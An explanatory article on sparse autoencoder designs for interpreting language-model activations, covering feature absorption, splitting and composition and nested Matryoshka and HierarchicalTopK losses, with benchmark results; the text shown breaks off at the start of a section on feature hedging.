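# Variants of sparse autoencoders for interpretability: nested, multilayer, skip-connected, gradient-informed and mixture-of-experts designs

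## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what goes wrong in the plain design?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model, so that people can interpret that activity. It rewrites a vector of numbers from inside the model as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. If the method works, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as text in French or words that start with S. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internals produce its behavior. They descend from sparse coding, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the 1990s. By mid-2024, researchers were applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

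A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which works on one token at a time. The vector at any one of these places in the model, for one token, is called an activation. In the model GPT-2 Small, a residual-stream activation has 768 numbers.

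Reading those numbers one by one explains little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents each property it uses (a feature) as a direction in activation space. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are present at once. An activation would then be a sum of a few directions from a very long list, which an SAE is meant to recover.

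### The equations

Write $x$ for the activation. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an estimate of $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. It has an activation value $f_i$, which differs from token to token, and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$, which is the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus a bias, $\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i d_i$. The set of all decoder directions is the dictionary, and the number of them is its width, commonly thousands to millions. A latent "fires" on a token when its value is above zero. A latent is part of the SAE and is distinct from a feature, which is part of the model. Much of the trouble described below arises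 because latents fail to match features.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, and they call its average per token L0. But a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training, so the plain design penalises the sum instead.

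That substitution causes shrinkage, meaning that the penalty pulls every active latent toward zero, including those that should be active. For one latent with a unit-length direction and a feature present with strength $a$, the loss is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the latent's activation. The minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 is reconstructed as 0.9. The penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving all the activations and doubling the length of all the decoder directions halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers therefore usually force each decoder direction to have length one.

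Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, tested for shrinkage by freezing a trained decoder and the choice of active latents, then searching for the activation values that best rebuilt the input. For ReLU SAEs, these values were higher on average than the original ones, as shrinkage predicts. They found no such bias in SAEs trained without the L1 penalty. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two kinds, so shrinkage is not the only problem with the plain design.

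### Choosing which latents are active

ReLU has a second weakness, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy model. The encoder's output for a latent is high when its feature is present and low when it is absent, but the low values are often slightly above zero, so ReLU lets them through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes these false activations but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. A better rule would decide whether a latent is active separately from how active it is, and three such rules are now common.

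Gao and colleagues used TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. The training loss needs no sparsity penalty, only reconstruction error, because the experimenter sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. At equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU did, and the gap grew with dictionary width. Its drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to describe.

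BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, process $n$ tokens together and keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across the whole batch, so each token uses $k$ latents only on average. Some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which holds little information, was among those that used the fewest. After training, a token's active latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so they switch to a fixed threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of many batches.

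JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and sets the latent to zero unless its value exceeds that threshold, in which case the value passes through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pair this with a penalty on L0 itself. For any single input, a small change to a threshold almost never changes the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few inputs where its value was just above the threshold. The researchers estimate the slope of this average from inputs where the latent's value falls in a narrow window around the threshold, and use that estimate for training.

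The best rule depends on the measure. Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU at three sparsity levels on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at all three levels, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level. JumpReLU also needs a search over penalty strengths to reach a chosen L0. Most of the variants below start from one of these rules.

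### Measuring fidelity and readability

Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, where 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the average.

A small error can still fall on a direction the model needs. A second check therefore puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and records how much its next-token prediction loss rises. This is the added loss. Many papers report a rescaled version, loss recovered:

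$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation replaced by zeros. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

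Some latents never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of a dictionary die. They initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a small loss term that trains dead latents to model what the live ones missed. With both measures, 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent dictionary were dead. A latent can be dead because its value never rises above zero or, under TopK, because it never ranks among the $k$ largest. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates the worst case for TopK. When the average activation is very large compared with the variation around it, the latents aligned with that average rank among the $k$ largest on every input. The dead share then tends to $1 - k/n$ for a dictionary of $n$ latents, which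 is 99.2% for $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$.

Good sparsity and fidelity scores do not guarantee that a person can understand the latents. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate direction for each one, but it would explain nothing.

Automated interpretability is the usual way to test readability at scale. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measures run on more than 200 SAEs, has a language model read text on which a latent fires and write a description of the latent. A model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 fresh passages will activate the latent. Ten of the passages are picked at random, and the latent fires on the other four. The score is the judge's accuracy. It separates SAEs from raw neurons well, but often fails to separate one SAE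 design from another. Descriptions that are too broad can also score well on tests of this kind. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier scoring method gave a good score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop".

Sparse probing starts from a concept rather than a latent. The tester takes labelled text, for instance biographies of nurses and of other people, finds the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. With $k = 1$, high accuracy means one latent tracks the concept closely. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 such yes-or-no tasks, on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. SAEs clearly beat single coordinates of the residual stream, which reach an accuracy of about 0.65, but different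 SAEs score similarly.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

The loss rewards having few active latents but doesn't require them to correspond to the model's features, so a sparse autoencoder can reach a low loss in several ways without that correspondence.

Feature splitting happens when a general latent in a narrow dictionary is replaced by several specific ones in a wider dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary on Gemma 2 2B that had separate latents for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and capital "L", but no single latent for both. They consider this fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to spot and a user may even prefer them separate. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, are more concerned. If "punctuation mark" splits into commas,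 full stops and question marks, the dictionary loses the general concept, although the model may well be using it.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent remains but stops firing in cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin and colleagues' main example is a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S. It fires on most such tokens and has an F1 score of 0.81, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", where a different latent that fires on variants of that word is active instead.

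To test whether the "short" latent had taken over the spelling information, the researchers compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations to recognise a first letter. The latent's decoder direction aligned with the probe's about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so its contribution along the probe's direction was similar. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, so the model was using the absorbed "starts with S" component.

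Anyone who relied on the main latent as a detector would have missed "short" without any warning. Such a miss is tolerable for spelling but would be less tolerable for a latent used to detect deception.

Their absorption rate measures how often absorption happens. For each letter, they identify the main latents, adding another whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting is not counted as absorption. They then collect the tokens where none of the main latents fires but the linear probe identifies the letter correctly. One of these tokens counts as absorbed if a single latent has a clearly larger effect on the model's spelling than any other and points at least slightly along the probe direction. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

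This is a conservative count. It misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents do the absorbing together. It also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. For these reasons, Karvonen and colleagues changed the definition to the share of the SAE's representation of the letter that comes from absorbing latents instead of main ones. This covers partial absorption and works at every layer. They also plot one minus the score, so that higher is better. Absorption scores from papers that use different versions of the metric are not comparable.

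Feature composition occurs when a sparse autoencoder merges independent features into one latent. For example, if three colours and three shapes occur in any combination, six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active each time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can describe the same shapes with only one active. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue" alone, only for combinations such as "blue square".

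Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether latents in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents could be broken into smaller pieces. They trained a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to approximate each one as a sparse sum of "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The meta-latents explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

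### Why sparsity rewards absorption

A two-feature example shows the mechanism. Let $p$ be a parent direction ("starts with S") and $c$ a child direction ("short"), where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never occurs without the parent, so the inputs are $p$ and $p+c$, which we assume are equally common. We leave out the bias vectors because in real text the parent is missing from most inputs, so a constant could not stand in for it. We compare two dictionaries of two latents each.

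| Decoder directions | Active on $p$ | Active on $p+c$ | Average L0 | Average L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both inputs exactly. In the second, the first latent's encoder points along $p - c$, which gives 1 on the input $p$ and 0 on $p+c$. The second latent's encoder reads only $c$, scaled to give $\sqrt{2}$ when the child is present, and multiplying the decoder direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $p+c$. The losses therefore differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the second dictionary, where the parent latent means "starts with S, except *short*". Replacing L1 with another sparsity rule does not help. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can rebuild both inputs with the second dictionary but not with the first.

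Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They let a parameter $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder directions $p - \delta c$ and $c$ and decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the parent appears alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the expected L1 penalty is

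$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Their decoder direction $c + \delta p$ is longer than one, which makes absorption look a little cheaper than it is. Rescaling it to unit length raises the second latent's activation, and the total on $p+c$ becomes $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. That still falls all the way, from 2 to about 1.41. So under an L1 penalty, gradient descent can slide into absorption by small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

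A trained SAE does the same thing. Chanin and colleagues generated artificial data from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 (the child) occur only with feature 0 (the parent), changing nothing else, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The other two features were unaffected. Real features vary in strength, which softens the effect. A merged latent represents parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent sometimes fires weakly to make up the difference. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1.0, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. The researchers also found absorption in TopK SAEs they trained on a small Llama model.

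### Why wider dictionaries make it worse

Each merged latent takes up a place in the dictionary, and a narrow dictionary has few places, which are better used for general features. As width grows, rarer child features get their own latents, and each can absorb another part of its parent feature. Composition also increases with width. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the dictionary represents them separately and 100 if it represents every combination, so only a wide dictionary has room for the combinations.

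Leask and colleagues tested what the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a transplanted latent improves reconstruction, it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If it makes reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and now does so twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent. As a shortcut, they sorted latents by their similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE. The other 879 largely represented what the 768 had already covered, with fewer active at a time. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, a sign that they combine what those latents represent.

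Wider autoencoders therefore do cover more features, and keeping the autoencoder small does not avoid the problem. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

Two further measures from SAEBench show the practical harm. Both measure how setting latents to zero affects classifiers. This is a demanding test because a concept disappears only if the tester has found all the latents that carry it.

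Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. In one case Karvonen and colleagues train it on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it picks up gender along with profession. They zero a small number of latents that are most tied to gender, usually 20, and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

$$\frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

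where $A_{base}$ is accuracy before the change, $A_{abl}$ accuracy after it, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. A score of 1 means that removing those latents repaired the classifier completely.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes at once and doesn't need deliberately biased data. For each class, such as accountants, architects or dentists, the testers train a probe and find the latents that matter most to it. Zeroing the accountant latents should lower the accuracy of the accountant probe without affecting the other probes. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probe minus the average drop for the others, so higher is better.

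Karvonen and colleagues widened their dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B from about 4,000 latents to 16,000 and then 65,000. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose. Absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the nested Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most. These SCR scores came from zeroing 20 latents, which are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, but SCR also fell for most designs when they zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500. The declines may partly reflect limited training, because every width used the same 500 million tokens, which left less data per latent in the widest dictionaries. However, wider dictionaries also had better reconstruction and readability but worse absorption, SCR and TPP in Gemma Scope, a separate set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released with up to a million latents.

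Chanin and colleagues evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, with more at high width and at low L0 (few active latents per token). Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but tends to make individual latents harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how far any of these scores can be trusted.

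If tuning width and sparsity can't fix the problem, the remaining option is to change parts of the design. The plain loss scores the dictionary only as a whole, but it could also score parts of it separately. The latents have no links to one another, so nothing records that "short" is a case of "starts with S". Every activation passes through the entire encoder, but a router could send it to one of many smaller dictionaries. Neither the activation rule nor the loss accounts for how much a direction affects the model's output, which the model's gradients would show. The SAE takes activations from only one layer at a time. It is trained to reconstruct its input, but it could instead learn to predict an MLP's output from that input.

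## How do nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries keep general features intact?

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder, decoder and activation rule as a plain SAE but a different loss. Its latents have a fixed order, and the loss trains several prefixes, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation on their own. The shortest prefix contains the first few thousand latents, and the longest is the full dictionary. A general latent early in the order has to fire even on cases that a more specific later latent also covers, because the short prefixes don't include the later latent.

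Nesting began as a way to save computing power. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) used image models that represent each picture as a vector of 2,048 numbers. Such long vectors make a large collection slow to search, but cutting them short loses a lot of accuracy. The paper therefore trained a model to classify pictures from the first 8 numbers alone, from the first 16, and so on, doubling up to 2,048, and added the nine losses with equal weight. At each length, the shortened vector was at least as accurate as one from a model trained for that length only.

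Two posts independently applied this to SAEs in December 2024, about a week apart, and gave the method the same name. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) tested it on a small model trained on children's stories, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) tested it on Gemma 2 2B. Nabeshima and Bussmann were later joint first authors of the 2025 paper that supplies most of the evidence below.

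### The loss and the training step

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of prefix lengths. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - \Big(b_{dec} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i\Big) \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The last term is the small extra loss that revives dead latents. With only one prefix, the full dictionary, this is the ordinary BatchTopK loss. In their main experiment Bussmann and colleagues used five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents therefore count in all five errors, and the last 34,816 count in only one. A training step goes as follows:

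1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents for every token in the batch, as in a plain SAE.
2. BatchTopK chooses the active latents once for the whole dictionary, so the prefixes have no separate budgets.
3. The reconstruction starts out as the decoder bias.
4. The program adds the contributions of latents 1 to 2,048 and records the squared error.
5. It adds latents 2,049 to 6,144, records the error again, and continues in this way through the remaining three groups.
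6. It sums the five errors, adds the dead-latent term and updates all the weights.

After training, once a fixed threshold has replaced BatchTopK, a user can discard the later groups and still have a working, smaller SAE. In the 36,864-latent dictionary from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's post, about two thirds of the latents active on a typical token were among the first 2,304. Pruning is another way to get small dictionaries from a large one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that the importance of latents in a plain SAE follows a power law, so a few matter far more than the rest, and then compared pruning with nested training.

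The original dead-latent loss term trains dead latents to model the full dictionary's error, but a dead latent among the first few hundred belongs to a smaller prefix with a much larger error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) computes a separate term for each prefix, based on that prefix's own error. This worked better than the single term, especially at low L0.

Nabeshima sampled most prefix lengths at random, while Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixed theirs before training. Nabeshima used ten prefixes per batch. One was always the full dictionary, and the lengths of the others came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces short lengths much more often than long ones. With fixed lengths, a parent and a child in the same group are always present together, so the prefix losses do nothing to stop the child from absorbing the parent. Random lengths can separate any two latents, but Nabeshima notes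 that they rarely separate neighbours.

Bussmann and colleagues later compared fixed and random lengths on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. The scores were similar, though random lengths scored slightly lower on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Random lengths may also complicate training across several GPUs, so the team used fixed lengths on Gemma. Nabeshima had also re-sorted the latents at every batch to put the most important first, but later found that reconstruction was slightly better without re-sorting.

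### Why a prefix loss discourages absorption

In the parent and child example from the previous section, the inputs $p$ ("starts with S") and $p+c$ ("short") are equally common. The plain loss is lower for the absorbing dictionary because that dictionary is sparser.

In this example, a nested dictionary adds a second loss for a prefix of one latent, the parent. A parent latent that always fires reconstructs $p$ perfectly and misses only $c$ on the other input, a squared error of 1, so its average error is 0.5. An absorbing parent latent does not fire on $p+c$ and misses the whole vector, a squared error of 2, so its average error is 1.0. Absorption still lowers the average L1 penalty by about $0.29\lambda$, but this outweighs the extra 0.5 of error only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7, compared with 0.2 in the earlier shrinkage example.

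There is a third possibility, which is that the merged latent $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ comes first. It rebuilds $p+c$ exactly and is silent on $p$, so its average error is also 0.5. With equal frequencies, then, the prefix loss does not prefer the intact parent to this arrangement. But a child usually accounts for only a small share $q$ of its parent's occurrences, as "short" does among words that start with S, and then the intact parent has the lowest error of the three:

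| First latent | Error on $p$ | Error on $p+c$ | Average error | Average if $q = 0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent, always fires | 0 | 1 | $q$ | 0.1 |
| Parent, silent on $p+c$ | 0 | 2 | $2q$ | 0.2 |
| Merged, silent on $p$ | 1 | 0 | $1-q$ | 0.9 |

The method depends on general features being learned early. A reader of Nabeshima's post pointed out that a strong child feature could prevent this. Leaving out a parent feature of strength 2 that occurs on 30% of tokens adds 1.2 to the average squared error, while leaving out a child of strength 10 that occurs on 15% adds 15. Training would therefore probably fit the child first and merge the parent into it. The reader thought such pairs might never occur in real language models.

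A first latent that leans slightly from $p$ toward $c$ has a lower error than any of the three options. This leaning is called feature hedging, and the next section discusses it.

Prefixes also discourage latents that combine separate features. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, a prefix of six latents can represent every colour and every shape, but only six of the nine combinations. It therefore reconstructs the inputs better with separate colour and shape latents, provided that two latents can be active at once.

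### Tests on small models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested artificial data whose true features they knew. They arranged 20 features in a tree, with each child appearing only when its parent did, and trained a plain SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the plain SAE, a parent feature's latent stopped firing whenever one of its child features was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, each latent fired together with its own feature, and its decoder direction matched that feature apart from small overlaps with related ones. Nabeshima's earlier version of the test gave this result on most runs, but on some, one latent, or occasionally a few, got stuck in a bad state.

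The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nabeshima trained plain SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on it and tracked how individual latents changed as the dictionaries grew. One latent in the 300-latent SAE fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The 1,000-latent SAE has a very similar latent, but it often skips "Lily" and "Sue", which now have their own latents. In a plain SAE with 25,000 latents, no latent covers the general concept, and the closest match fires only on variants of "she". The latents' activations in that SAE therefore don't reveal that the model treats "Lily" as a female name.

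A Matryoshka SAE of the same size and sparsity kept the concept. It had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the original "female words" latent, along with separate latents for Lily and Sue.

To check that this example was representative, Nabeshima took every latent in the small SAEs, found the latent in each large SAE whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and averaged these correlations. For the smaller of the small SAEs, the Matryoshka SAEs gave better matches than plain SAEs at most places in the model, except the residual stream before the first layer and the output of the first attention block. Nabeshima still saw some apparent absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, but less often than in plain SAEs.

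Reconstruction was a little worse than with a plain SAE. At equal L0, a Matryoshka SAE often did about as well as a plain SAE with 0.4 times as many latents. Nabeshima argues that this comparison is biased, because absorption lowers L0. Any method that removes absorption will therefore tend to look worse on a plot of reconstruction against L0.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 320. The researchers compared them with six other designs from SAEBench, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, using the same training data in the same order. BatchTopK is the most informative comparison because it differs from the Matryoshka SAE only in the loss.

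| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The drop in absorption is very large for a loss of two percentage points in variance explained. The December 2024 post found a similar contrast at layer 8 with a smaller dictionary, about 0.03 against 0.29. However, first letters are a favourable case for nesting because there are only 26 and they are common, so they fit easily into the first 2,048 latents. A rarer parent feature might end up in the last group with its children, where no prefix separates them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 follow-up, notes that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or composed.

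Matryoshka dictionaries explained less of the variance in Gemma's activations than the other designs did, but at higher L0, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by about the same amount. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents may capture more of what the model uses.

On the two concept-removal tests, SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six alternatives. Both tests zero a small number of latents, so one would expect this result if each concept sits in fewer latents. On sparse probing, the Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and scored highest of all at low L0.

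The probing result is less certain than the others. In their 2024 post, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found no advantage on sparse probing, and scores did not rise steadily with the number of nested groups included. Scores should have risen, because each larger dictionary contains all the smaller ones. The researchers suspected that their method for choosing which latents to probe was at fault.

Composition also fell in the Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with the most similar one in the same SAE, and the average similarity was much lower in the Matryoshka SAEs. They also trained meta-SAEs, the small SAEs that break decoder directions into shared pieces. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's decoder directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. The Matryoshka figure is still large, so those latents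 also share a good deal of structure.

Nesting hardly changed how easy a typical latent is to describe. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, automated interpretability scores for 1,000 latents were comparable to BatchTopK's. In the 2024 post, all scores fell between 0.84 and 0.88. The early groups scored slightly above BatchTopK and the later groups slightly below, but the difference may be noise. So nesting mostly changes which concepts have their own latent and how completely that latent covers them.

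Increasing the width harmed Matryoshka SAEs much less than it harms other designs. They improved or held steady on almost every measure as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Because the large dictionary already contains the smaller ones, there is much less reason to train several widths and choose among them.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where the rules supply a list of features that a good dictionary should contain. Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the alternatives at matching those features or recovering the board state, and on the chess model they were slightly worse when L0 was 150 or more. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already a large fraction of them, and they give more weight to their results on Gemma. The small number of dimensions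 may explain the decline at high L0, but it doesn't explain the lack of improvement at low L0.

Other researchers have since adopted the nested loss. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries combine it with JumpReLU (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, 2026) applied it to a fashion recommender system, where early latents captured broad product categories and later latents captured narrower ones.

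### The price of nesting

Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE. The decoder runs only once, but training requires computing and differentiating five errors.

The other drawback is worse reconstruction, though the amount can be adjusted. Bussmann and colleagues trained variants on 200 million tokens and found that most changes improved some measures of quality and worsened others. When they weighted each prefix's error by the number of latents it added, the full dictionary counted for more. The reconstructions then disturbed Gemma's predictions about as little as BatchTopK's, but absorption and SCR got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the reconstructions disturbed Gemma's predictions much more and interpretability scores fell. They chose five prefixes with equal weights.

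Absorption at low L0 fell further when each group of latents learned only from its own prefix's error, without influence from the longer prefixes. But sparse probing, SCR and the effect on Gemma's predictions got worse. Early latents apparently benefit from being trained for their role in the full dictionary as well as in the short prefixes.

### Nesting over the number of active latents

A related method nests something else. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, wanted a single SAE that works at many levels of sparsity. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the active latents on each token by strength. The strongest latent must rebuild the activation as well as it can by itself, then the strongest two together, and so on up to $K$:

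$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. The ranking changes from token to token and does not depend on a latent's position in the dictionary.

Balagansky and colleagues trained one such SAE, with $K = 128$ and 65,536 latents, on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At 32, 64 and 128 active latents, it reconstructed activations as well as or better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for each number. An ordinary TopK SAE trained at 128 reconstructs poorly when a user cuts the number of active latents to 32, partly because many of its latents then almost never fire. HierarchicalTopK kept far more of them in use. Its interpretability score was also nearly the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 scored lower than those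 trained at 32. Each training step took about 1% longer than an equally optimised TopK step, and computing the error at every eighth value of $j$ worked as well as computing it at every value.

The benefit stops at the largest number of active latents used in training. Above 128, the BatchTopK SAE kept improving, though researchers rarely use so many. Reconstruction may also be somewhat worse on other models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting weights and counted the latents that had a close match in almost none of the other runs. With 64 active latents, these made up 2.8% of the dictionary for HierarchicalTopK and 9.8% for TopK, so HierarchicalTopK learned a more repeatable dictionary. But it explained 87.6% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK.

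HierarchicalTopK is unlikely to prevent absorption, though Balagansky and colleagues did not measure this. In the parent-child example, the intact dictionary needs two latents to rebuild $p+c$, so its strongest latent alone leaves an error of 1. The absorbing dictionary rebuilds the same input with one latent and no error. Averaged over both inputs and over $j = 1$ and $j = 2$, the loss is 0.25 for the intact dictionary and 0 for the absorbing one, so this kind of nesting favours absorption. Bussmann raised a similar objection when a reader of the 2024 post suggested nesting only over the latents that fire on a given token. Once "elephant" has absorbed "starts with E", the general latent no longer fires on that word, and none of the losses for that word would penalise it for not firing.

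## What goes wrong in nested dictionaries?

The short prefixes that protect general features in a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow dictionaries. A prefix has too few latents for every feature the model uses, so its reconstruction always misses part of the activation. Training can recover some of the missing part by tilting a latent toward features that often occur with its own. A latent for "starts with S" would then also contain a little of "short" and of every other common S word. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this problem.

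### Why a narrow prefix tilts

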